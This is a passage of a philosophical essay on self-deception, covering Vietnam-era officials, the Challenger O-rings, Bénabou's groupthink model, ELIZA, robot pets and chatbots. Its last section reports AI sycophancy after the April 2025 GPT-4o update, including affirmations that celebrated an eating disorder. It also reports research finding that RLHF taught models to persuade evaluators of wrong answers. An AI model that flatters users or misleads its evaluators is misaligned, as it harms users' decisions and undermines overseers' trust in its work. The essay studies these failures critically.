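In the story of the sentry, the sentry lies first and then comes to believe his own lie. Arendt thinks the order was reversed in Washington: "The deceivers started with self-deception." The officials could not have got their belief from the public, whom they never really convinced. Newspapers and broadcasters were reporting more or less the truth. Instead, she argues, high office and great self-assurance made the officials so certain they could manipulate opinion that they assumed in advance that the public would believe them. When the public did not, they ignored that fact along with the others.

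In Arendt's account, the officials deceived themselves about public relations. She says they were convinced they would succeed there, not on the battlefield. Many of them seem to have had few illusions about the war itself. She writes that they made nearly all their decisions knowing they probably couldn't carry them out. In 1964, the Pentagon official John McNaughton was already considering how to persuade the world, if South Vietnam collapsed, that it had been a uniquely hopeless case. If he sounded more confident in public, he was deceiving other people about the war but apparently not himself.

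Arendt also denies that self-deception explains the "problem-solvers", the analysts from universities and think tanks who knew what the intelligence reports said. They turned political questions into probabilities and costs, and kept trusting their calculations even though the predicted results never came. In her view, a self-deceiver must still be able to tell facts from theories, and the problem-solvers no longer did. Mele's account has no such requirement, so they may have been self-deceived if they trusted their methods because they wanted to succeed, but not if they had simply learned to think that way.

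Some of the falsehoods have simpler explanations. Officers in the field wrote progress reports knowing that their superiors would judge them by those reports. One American division commander rebuked an adviser who kept reporting that the Viet Cong still held hamlets in his district: "Son, you're writing our own report card in this country." Excessive secrecy left other officials ignorant. When the Pentagon Papers became public, the White House and the State Department could not find their copies. But neither explanation shows why officials read accurate reports and then disregarded them. Those cases are the best evidence for self-deception in Washington, though officials who privately accepted the reports and ignored them for political reasons would have left much the same record.

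### Derrida's objection

In *History of the Lie* (1997), an essay that also appears in his book *Without Alibi*, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida objects to Arendt's description of self-deception. He insists, like Plato and Augustine, that a lie is not an error. Officials who believe a falsehood are not knowingly deceiving anyone, so Derrida thinks it is wrong to say that they are lying to themselves. He wants a different name for their condition and an explanation that takes account of the unconscious, which he says Arendt neglects.

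This is a fair criticism of Arendt, who treats self-deception as part of the history of lying. But it doesn't count against the idea of self-deception itself, since people can deceive themselves in Mele's sense without lying to themselves or holding an unconscious belief.

Derrida also complains that Arendt overlooks that some statements can create facts, as when a declaration establishes a state or a border. This bears on the Pentagon Papers because many officials were mainly concerned with America's credibility. A country is credible to the extent that its allies believe it will keep its promises, so an official who insists that it is credible may help to make this true. But an official's announcement that bombing has broken an enemy's will can't make that true.

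*The Dignity of Truth* (2024) defends Arendt against another of Derrida's criticisms, that she has too much faith that factual truth can survive lies. It argues that she does recognise a kind of lie, self-deception, that could put an end to all truth.

### How a group can believe something

Arendt writes about individual officials, but people also attribute beliefs to organisations, as in "NASA believed that the shuttle was safe". In the summative sense, this means that most of the relevant people at NASA believed it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes a different kind of belief, which a group may hold even if no member personally does.

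Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a corporate board committed to whatever its chief executive recommends. If she recommends buying a rival company, the board believes it is a good idea, even if each director privately thinks it foolish.

A joint commitment differs from a set of personal decisions because no member can cancel it alone. Suppose a safety panel agrees as a group that a seal is an acceptable risk. If one member then tells a meeting that the seal is dangerous, the others can reproach her for going back on the agreement. She can avoid this by making clear that she is giving her personal opinion.

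Some philosophers reply that Gilbert has described a policy and not a belief, since a panel can decide what its position is but people cannot usually decide what to believe. The distinction matters for self-deception. If every member privately thinks the seal is dangerous but they announce that it is safe, they are lying on the panel's behalf, and it would be odd to excuse them on the ground that the panel had deceived itself.

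A group therefore needs more than joint commitment to deceive itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must also have evidence against its belief and hold the belief because of motives it has as a group. It seems reasonable to add that the group must rely on the belief in its own decisions. A panel that calls the seal safe in press releases but secretly orders a replacement is only stating an official position, not deceiving itself.

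The political philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti has given the most detailed account of how governments deceive themselves, in *Political Self-Deception* (2018). She regards self-deception as the unintended result of things people do intentionally. For example, a minister may ask for more evidence on one side of a question without planning to mislead himself. Colleagues who share his wishes are likely to approve of the request and welcome its results.

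One of Galeotti's cases is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964. The Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships twice, but the second attack almost certainly never happened. Arendt cites it as a plain case of deceiving Congress, in which the enemy knew the facts and the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee did not. Galeotti suggests that officials who were ready to retaliate may first have persuaded themselves that confused reports from the ships described a real attack. Both readings can be right if the officials believed in the attack but hid their reasons for doubting it. Even then, only a few powerful people would have deceived themselves, not the government as a body.

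Galeotti proposes that organisations protect themselves by accepting constraints before they know which unwelcome facts they will have to face. A government might, for instance, let independent critics examine its evidence for going to war. An official who is already deceiving himself is unlikely to see why he needs such critics.

### The O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it did not work properly in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers.

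The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage looked weaker than it was because the participants considered only the earlier flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. It found that O-rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

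The biologist Robert Trivers interprets the disaster as a case of organisational self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that NASA's strong incentives to present the risks as small led its safety unit to mishandle and misrepresent data about the O-rings. He compares NASA's leaders to the conscious part of a mind. Others at NASA knew about the danger, but their knowledge stayed in parts of the organisation that were "inaccessible to consciousness".

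This comparison makes the static paradox easy to avoid, because an engineer and a manager can hold contradictory beliefs more easily than one person can. But it also makes it harder to tell who deceived themselves. Managers who never heard about the danger were uninformed, and managers who believed the warnings and concealed them were deceiving others. Trivers's account requires managers whose wishes affected which warnings reached them or how seriously they took them. The managers in the pre-launch discussion heard a warning and dismissed it, but that alone doesn't establish that they dismissed it because of a wish.

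In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the same events without assuming that anyone's wishes distorted their beliefs. Engineers had expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When it did on a flight in 1981, they investigated, concluded that the joint still had a sufficient safety margin, and kept flying. Later damage seemed familiar. When it was worse than before, they analysed it and extended the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

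Each of these decisions seemed reasonable given the one before, and each successful flight seemed to confirm that judgement. Even the engineers who opposed the launch had gone along with earlier judgements that the risk was acceptable, which made their warning harder to defend. Vaughan acknowledges that people at NASA were under pressure to keep to the schedule. But on her account, conscientious engineers could have become just as falsely confident without particularly wanting to believe the O-rings were safe.

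Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than Trivers does, because the standards slipped gradually and through formal reviews. Trivers may have a stronger case for the final evening. Thiokol's engineers felt that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Managers might have reversed the burden of proof without noticing because they badly wanted to launch, but they might also have done so because two dozen successful flights had convinced them that the seals worked.

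To tell the explanations apart, one could give the flight records, in order, to engineers with no stake in the shuttle and ask at each stage whether they would approve another flight. If they accepted the growing damage as readily as NASA did, there would be little need to explain NASA's decisions by wishful thinking.

### How one person's denial can encourage another's

Even if wishes distort beliefs in organisations, colleagues could correct one another. The psychologist Irving Janis, who studied the escalation in Vietnam among other decisions, called their failure to do so "groupthink" and listed pressure on dissenters among its symptoms. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) offers a different explanation in *Groupthink*. In his model, one person's denial can encourage another's by making the truth more painful, even though nobody bullies anyone or learns anything from what the others do.

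Suppose that Nina and Omar own a company that is developing a battery. Both are initially 90% confident that the design is sound. They then read the same test report, and events unfold in three stages:

1. If the report is bad, each can accept it or suppress it, for example by finding fault with the test. Suppressing it costs 0.2 in mental effort.
2. Each decides whether to keep working, which costs 1, or to stop. While they wait for the outcome, they look forward to it or dread it. Each unit of payoff that they expect is worth half a unit in present feelings.
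3. The battery goes on sale. If the design is sound, each person who kept working earns 5 for herself or himself and 5 for the other. If it is faulty, each person who kept working costs both of them 5.

In Bénabou's notation, Nina's final payoff is θ[αe + (1 − α)e′]. The term e is 1 if Nina keeps working and 0 if she stops, and e′ is defined the same way for Omar. The value of the project, θ, is 10 if the design is sound and −10 if it is faulty. The weight α is the share of the payoff that depends on Nina's own work, here one half. To get her total, we add her feelings while waiting, which equal s (here 0.5) times the payoff she expects, and subtract her costs. In this example, later payoffs count as much as earlier ones.

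Now suppose the report is bad, and Omar accepts it and stops working. If Nina does the same, her total is 0. If she suppresses the report, she expects a payoff of 10, and looking forward to it adds 5 to her total. But suppressing the report and continuing to work subtracts 1.2, and the battery's failure subtracts 5. Her total is 5 − 1.2 − 5 = −1.2, so she does better to accept the report.

If Omar suppresses the news and keeps working, Nina will lose 5 whatever she does. If she accepts the news and stops, she also dreads that loss, which lowers her payoff by another 2.5, to −7.5.

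If Nina suppresses the news as well, they both keep working, and she loses 10 in addition to her costs of 1.2, but she can be hopeful while she waits. If she habitually suppresses bad news, she knows she would remember any report as good, so her memory of this one isn't evidence and she goes back to being 90% confident. She expects a payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is worth 4 in present feelings. Her total is 4 − 1.2 − 10 = −7.2, slightly better than −7.5.

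| | Nina accepts the news | Nina suppresses the news |
|---|---|---|
| Omar accepts the news | 0 | −1.2 |
| Omar suppresses the news | −7.5 | −7.2 |

Omar is in the same position as Nina, so there are two stable patterns. Either both face the facts or both deny them, depending on which each expects the other to do. Bénabou calls the underlying mechanism the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Nina loses 5 from Omar's denial whether or not she accepts the news, but she dreads that loss only if she accepts it.

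Denial is contagious in this way only if it harms the other person. Suppose instead that a faulty battery would still sell for a little, so that each person who kept working would earn Nina and Omar 0.5 each. This is less than the cost of working, so someone who accepted the news would stop. But if Omar kept working out of misplaced optimism, Nina would benefit. The truth would then be easier for her to face, so she would have less reason to deny it. Bénabou thinks this is why optimism can be good for a sports team or a new business and dangerous for a bank with risky investments.

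Two stable patterns are possible only if denial does enough harm. The condition is (1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL), where q is the initial confidence that the project is good, and θH and θL are its values in the good and bad cases. The right side is the loss caused by the other partner's denial, here 0.5 × 10 = 5. The left side is the temptation to deny bad news regardless of what the other partner does, here 0.1 × 20 = 2. With these numbers, both patterns are stable if s, the weight given to feelings about the future, is between about 0.48 and 0.62. Below that range, both partners accept bad news, and above it, both suppress it.

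People may therefore deny facts in a group that they would accept on their own. Suppose s is 0.7 and Nina works alone, so she bears the full loss of 10 from a faulty battery. Suppressing the news would give her 7 − 1.2 − 10 = −4.2, so she accepts it. In the partnership, half the damage from her work falls on Omar. Even if he accepts the news, suppressing it now gives her 7 − 1.2 − 5 = 0.8, so she suppresses it. Omar reasons the same way, and both end up much worse off than if they had stopped.

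With s at 0.5 again, the partners would prefer to be realists if they could choose before the report arrived. Realists average 12.6 over good and bad reports, and habitual deniers about 11. Deniers lose heavily when the news is bad, and they can't fully enjoy good news because they can't be sure it is genuine. But once they have done the work, someone who reminds them of the bad report only spoils their hopes. Bénabou infers that organisations should protect whistle-blowers and critics in advance, which is close to what Galeotti recommends.

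The model also applies to hierarchies. If a manager's mistakes can lead to workers losing their jobs, but the workers' mistakes do her little harm, then her denial makes denial more attractive to them, while theirs doesn't make it more attractive to her. Bénabou therefore expects subordinates to follow their leaders into realism or denial. The analysts who wrote the accurate intelligence reports on Vietnam fit the model, since Arendt describes them as relatively independent and not needing to show good results. Thiokol's engineers fit it less well, because they objected even though their company depended on the boosters.

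Nina and Omar are an example of joint self-deception. Omar contributes by making the truth worse for Nina, and he need not know that he is doing this. He does not deceive her, since he gives her no false information. Unlike two friends who reassure each other about a diagnosis, Nina does not take Omar's confidence as evidence that the battery works.

### What the model assumes and how to test it

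Bénabou assumes that people get pleasure or pain from what they expect, that they can influence what they remember or attend to, and that they do so when they gain more than they lose by it. He leaves open whether they do this consciously. If Nina consciously works out what she would gain by suppressing the report, the dynamic paradox returns, but her wishes may influence her attention without her planning it. Bénabou also shows that his main result does not depend on distorted memory. In another version of the model, people prefer not to find out early, and if one person's ignorance exposes another to more risk, the other becomes more inclined to stay ignorant too.

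He cites experiments that support his assumptions about individuals. In one, Guy Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers and asked them to predict a future price. Their predictions varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or a low price, even though they were paid for accuracy.

Evidence from organisations is less direct. One study that Bénabou cites found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, which suggests that they were not knowingly deceiving their customers about the market. But they may have shared a mistaken theory of house prices, which would explain their behaviour without wishful thinking or contagion. Enron's employees held on average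 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never moved out of it, but inertia or loyalty could explain that.

Bénabou's most distinctive prediction is that the effect of other people's denial on a person depends on whether it harms or helps her. Experimenters could test this by giving pairs of strangers the same bad news about a joint investment, telling each whether the other had kept investing, and paying them for accurate forecasts. A partner's misguided investment would cost the participant money in some pairs and earn her money in others. If Bénabou is right, learning that the partner had kept investing should make participants more optimistic when the partner's investment harms them and less optimistic when it helps them. If people merely copy each other, learning this should make them more optimistic in both cases.

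## ELIZA and robot pets

Nina suppresses a bad report partly because of Omar, who has beliefs and wishes of his own. A simple computer program has neither, yet some people who used one became convinced that it understood them. Because the program does so little, its users must create much of the illusion themselves.

### How ELIZA answered

*ELIZA*, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), describes a program that people at MIT used by typing messages on a typewriter connected to a shared computer. The program took its rules from a separate file called a script. With its best-known script, it replied much like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by turning their remarks back to them.

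Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me." ELIZA produces an answer in four steps:

1. It scans the sentence for words on a list of keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns listed under "you" until one fits. The pattern that fits here is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
3. It divides the sentence accordingly into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. It inserts the third part into a stock phrase and types "What makes you think I hate you".

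ELIZA does this without using the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed "admire", ELIZA would have asked what made her think it admired her.

ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" ranks above "I" because people who talk about everybody often have someone particular in mind, so ELIZA can ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained the word "my".

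Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and her psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum points out that the patient makes this assumption herself, and that it preserves her sense of being heard and understood. She may then credit the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight, which she also supplies herself.

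John made a similar inference when Mary told him about Valentino's illness, but she chose her words so that he would make it. ELIZA's question about boats has no purpose for the user to discover. But Weizenbaum acknowledged that one of the main aims in using ELIZA until then had been to conceal its lack of understanding.

He thought users would defend the illusion only up to a point. They might explain away a strange reply, and even think better of their partner for it, but once the explanations became too strained, the whole illusion could collapse.

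### What its users believed

Weizenbaum reported, without giving a number, that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In his most famous story, his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his accounts of this from 1967 and 1976. In the 1976 account, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

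The story is poor evidence of delusion. The secretary may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed about her private life. People keep their diaries private without thinking that a diary understands them.

Weizenbaum's published conversation between ELIZA and an unnamed "young lady" is not a reliable record either. The Eliza Archaeology project found several versions of it. In a copy from March 1965 she hopes to get along with her father, but in the 1966 article she hopes to get along with her mother. Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations and tidied up the result. The published version is good evidence of what ELIZA could produce, but it provides little evidence of how a typical user behaved.

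### Banal deception

In *Deceitful Media*, the media scholar Simone Natale (2021) argues that illusions like ELIZA's are a normal part of how people use computers. He calls them "banal deception" to distinguish them from deliberate attempts to mislead. In 2018, Google played a recording of its program Duplex phoning a hair salon to make a booking. The synthetic voice paused and hesitated, and the employee who answered apparently took it for a person. Some critics called this outright deception, while others suspected that Google had doctored the recording. Natale thinks such disputes distract from illusions that don't depend on anyone mistaking a machine for a human.

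People hardly notice banal deception. When the researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed users of voice assistants such as Siri, they wondered whether the assistant was making them lazy or whether it was rude to talk to a phone in company, not where the boundary between humans and machines lay. The illusion is also useful to them, since a device they can address like a person fits more easily into a household.

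Users take part in the deception by filling in what the technology leaves out. They imagine a personality, and perhaps a gender and a social class, from a voice and a name. Natale suggests that this is why voice assistants have become more influential than humanoid robots, which leave less to the imagination. He also compares users to cinema audiences, who "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception" because they enjoy it. Some people wish their assistant goodnight although they know it does not sleep as they do.

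Unlike lying, banal deception does not require anyone to say something they believe to be false, and the user usually benefits from it. Natale still calls it "deception" instead of "illusion" because designers study how people react to machines and work to produce the effect. In a later article, *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) criticises theories that treat deception as a breakdown in communication, caused by a fault or by someone's intention to lie.

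Natale anticipates the objection that his concept makes deception indistinguishable from normal perception. He replies that deception ranges from fraud to effects that nobody recognises as deceptive, and that its acceptability depends on its consequences. But this does not explain what these cases have in common. On the usual definition, the common feature would be a false belief, yet someone can say goodnight to a machine that she knows doesn't sleep without having one.

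A user who knows that a companion chatbot such as Replika is only a program may still be mistaken about what it is for. Natale observes that the chatbot's charm would seem less innocent if its makers used people's affection for it to influence their politics.

### Whether "complicit" is too harsh

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply Natale's idea to current chatbots. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own. They contrast chatbots with "dark patterns", interface designs that lead people into choices they did not intend. An inspector can find a hidden unsubscribe button in a screenshot, but the effects of a friendly conversational style build up over months, so they want audits that follow long interactions.

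They describe the resulting deception as "co-produced". A chatbot's developers train it to be agreeable, partly by favouring answers people prefer, and its users bring expectations from human conversation. To keep the conversation flowing, users respond as they would to a person, which reinforces the impression that they are talking to one.

Narwane and colleagues concede that it may seem "harsh" to imply that users are complicit in their own manipulation, but they defend the idea on practical grounds. If users play a part, "conscious or otherwise", in the deception, they may be able to stop, and researchers could help them with education and software tools.

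This is a good reason to study what users contribute, but it does not make them complicit. People can learn to recognise fraudulent emails without ever having colluded with the fraudsters. Complicity requires suspicion, and an unconscious habit of hearing a person behind fluent text involves none.

Narwane and colleagues' main example is Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking help from other people. Narwane and colleagues think the case raises the question of whether users become active participants in their own deception, though they add that children are less able to resist. Whatever the court decides about OpenAI, a distressed teenager who confides in a program that seems to care about him is not an accomplice in the deception.

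### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

It is unclear whether ELIZA's users needed a false belief to enjoy the conversation. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) argued that owners of robot pets do need one to benefit much from them. He was writing about proposals to give such robots to lonely old people. The best-known model was Sony's AIBO, a plastic dog that could wag its tail and chase a ball. Sony claimed in its promotional material that AIBO had "real emotions and instincts".

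His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most important benefits of a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences and can return affection.
2. A robot feels nothing, so it can only imitate its side of such a relationship.
3. An owner can therefore love a robot as she would love a dog only if she believes, at some level, that it loves her back.
4. She knows perfectly well that it is a robot, so the belief must be subconscious.

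Sparrow thinks that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls it a weak duty, and accepts that some self-deception is useful and may even be virtuous. But he thinks it is wrong to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship because of a delusion. In support, he imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are at parties and on skiing trips. They would be delighted, but he expects most people to find this an unacceptable response to their loneliness, even if the grandparents agreed to it.

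He does not object to robots as entertainment, and suspects that most of the roughly 90,000 people who had bought an AIBO thought of it as a clever toy. He also says that his argument would no longer hold if someone built a robot with a real personality. *How Should We Treat Pet Robots?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still includes self-deception among the ethical concerns about robot pets.

Sparrow places most of the blame on the people who design or sell a robot. They act wrongly if they intend owners to be deluded about it, and perhaps even if they merely foresee the delusion. He finds it over-dramatic to call the owners' own mistake unethical, and suggests it is closer to foolishness.

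Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create false beliefs whether or not anyone intends it. They are responding to philosophers who had argued that Paro, a furry robot seal used in the care of old people, deceives nobody, since it can comfort them without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey consider unintended deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. If they are right, a company can't excuse itself by saying that it never meant anyone to think its robot had feelings. The company chose how the robot would look and behave, while the owner mostly reacted to it.

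The two positions differ on whether a harmless illusion is objectionable. If an old man believes that his robot loves him, and is happier and no lonelier for it, Sparrow's view is that he has wasted his affection. Sharkey and Sharkey would object only if the illusion caused some harm.

### Pretending and believing

Sparrow infers a hidden belief from the owner's feelings. But readers cry over Anna Karenina's death without believing at any level that she existed. Philosophers call this the paradox of fictional emotions, because pity seems to require the belief that someone is suffering. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno draws on attempts to solve the paradox and denies that affection for a robot pet has to be sentimental. Mele made a similar objection to the hidden belief that Quattrone and Tversky inferred from their cold-water experiment.

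Several philosophers have since described chatbots in the same way. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, regard conversations with them as an elaborate form of make-believe, in which users imagine that the chatbot has a life of its own and does things while they are away. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* gives a related account of robots, in which people see the machinery, take it to depict a character, and pretend to interact with that character. People also recognise that designers and owners are responsible for the robot. *Robot Betrayal* (2020) argues that a robot which gives signs of feelings it lacks is not best described as deceiving people.

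If this is right, users take a very active part in the illusion, but they are not deceived about the machine. They resemble the car buyer who knows outright that the gearbox is failing. To be complicit in their own deception, they would have to be doing something between pretending and believing.

Suppose a companion chatbot sends "I missed you today" to three users. Ines enjoys the message as she would a line in a novel, and would say that the program did nothing while she was out. Paul believes that it really missed him. Greta would say the same as Ines if asked, but she leaves a dinner with friends early because she feels bad about neglecting the chatbot. Ines is pretending and Paul is mistaken. Greta half-believes, and if she avoids thinking about whether the chatbot missed her because she suspects it didn't, she is helping to deceive herself.

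Real people can be hard to classify. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes a woman who had planned to sell Lila, one of her robot dogs, but changed her mind when a buyer arrived with $850. She said she knew the dogs had no feelings, but felt guilty when she played with the other two. Her refusal to sell proves little, since people also keep worthless watches for sentimental reasons. Her guilt is more like Greta's, because people normally feel guilty towards someone they think they have wronged.

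Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* summarises a study that describes users as more like Ines. According to the study, people become attached to chatbots yet wipe the chatbots' memories or switch them off without hesitation, because they intuitively recognise the relationship as make-believe. This explanation fits people who readily delete a chatbot, but not Lila's owner.

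Zhan and colleagues (2025) examined which deceptive behaviours people perceive in chatbots. Narwane and colleagues report that over-simplified answers were the most frequent, at about 54%. This finding concerns the quality of the answers and does not show what people take the chatbot to be.

Some people pretend and others seem to half-believe, but these studies and stories don't establish how many do each. People who install a companion app usually know it is a program, so probably few are completely mistaken about that. Half-belief may be much more common than surveys would suggest. If a questionnaire asked only whether the chatbot has feelings, Greta would answer no and the researchers would count her with Ines.

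Even Ines can be deceived about other things. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words have meaning only within a make-believe, but that people can still learn facts from them, much as they do from testimony. If so, they can pick up errors the same way. If the chatbot tells Ines that her business plan is brilliant, she may go on pretending that a friend said so while sincerely believing that the plan is good.

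## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts support. If a chatbot tells Ines that her business plan is brilliant, one reason may be that other people have approved of similar answers.

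### From launch to withdrawal

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

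OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It described no test of the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed.

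Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

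OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

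OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week as the longer account, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with people who tire of compliments or find out that the advice was bad. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. In the survey by Weeks and colleagues, conducted months after diagnosis, cancer patients who wrongly thought that chemotherapy might cure them gave their doctors higher ratings. OpenAI's later promises to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over such problems even when users like the model, address this problem more directly.

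### How votes become flattery

Training a model on people's preferences usually involves these steps:

1. The developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This is pretraining.
2. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, which people or other models have written. This is supervised fine-tuning.
3. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
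4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from straying too far from where it started.

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up judges one answer instead of comparing two, but a developer can turn that rating into a reward in much the same way.

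Suppose raters choose between a flattering answer and a frank one, and 55% pick the flattering one. In the standard model of such choices, the odds that people prefer one answer to another are e raised to the difference between the two answers' rewards. The flattering answer's reward is therefore higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's reward and w is the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. If w is 0.1 and the flattering answer's reward is 0.20 higher than the other's, the odds of flattery are multiplied by e^(0.20/0.1), which is about 7.4. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then flatter about 88% of the time.

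This figure depends on the penalty weight, which the developer, not the raters, sets. The model would flatter 55% of the time with a weight of 1, matching the vote, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.05.

The 45% who preferred the frank answer also get the flattering one 88% of the time, as do people who never voted, because the reward model has learned to give each answer the same score for every reader. The losing side in an election also has to live with the result, but voters know that they are choosing for everyone.

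The outcome also depends on how often the model flattered before. The same training would raise the rate of flattery from 20% to about 65%, or from 1% to about 7%. A model that never flattered would not start, because, as Shapira and colleagues stress, this kind of training amplifies an existing tendency but does not create one.

Another of their results implies that a majority for flattery isn't always enough for training to increase it. Suppose a model has one frank answer and ten equally likely flattering ones, and initially flatters half the time. Nine of the flattering answers are tactful, and each beats the frank answer 55% of the time. The tenth is so gushing that it loses to the frank answer 95% of the time, which pulls the average reward for flattery below the reward for frankness. Very light training, with a penalty weight of 10, therefore makes the model flatter slightly less than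 before. With a weight of 0.1, the gushing answer almost disappears, the tactful ones become more common, and the model flatters about 87% of the time. Training on approval may therefore remove the flattery that people dislike and increase the kind they accept, which is also what Eylon and Heyd's crafty flatterer learns to do.

In these examples, the raters pick answers they like, and the developer tries to please them. The trained model then gives the answers a deliberate flatterer would give, though nobody sets out to deceive anyone.

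### What raters reward

The figure of 55% is invented but realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its models. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted which answer people chose. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favored truthful answers.

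Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared an answer that argued persuasively for the misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction in 95% of cases. This figure probably overstates the model's bias toward agreement, because the sycophantic answer was detailed and the bare correction was very short. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

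People did better than chance on the same task, mostly choosing the explained corrections, but they were less reliable when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who held the misconceptions. A rater who voted for a sycophantic answer was therefore reading praise or agreement meant for someone else. If he voted for it because it convinced him, he was a trusting listener misled by a good argument rather than by vanity.

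*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives more reason to think that some approval comes from people who have been fooled. The researchers compared ordinary training, which used an imperfect reward, with training on a perfect reward, which counted only whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Models trained on the perfect reward became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. When answering questions, these models gave correct answers with unconvincing explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

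Unlike in these experiments, the person who clicks ChatGPT's thumbs-up has usually asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the same people write the questions and judge the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistake tends to prefer an answer that repeats it, and when users rate answers to their own questions, the rater always shares the mistake. They did not test this conjecture, but if it is right, the signal OpenAI added in April 2025 was particularly risky.

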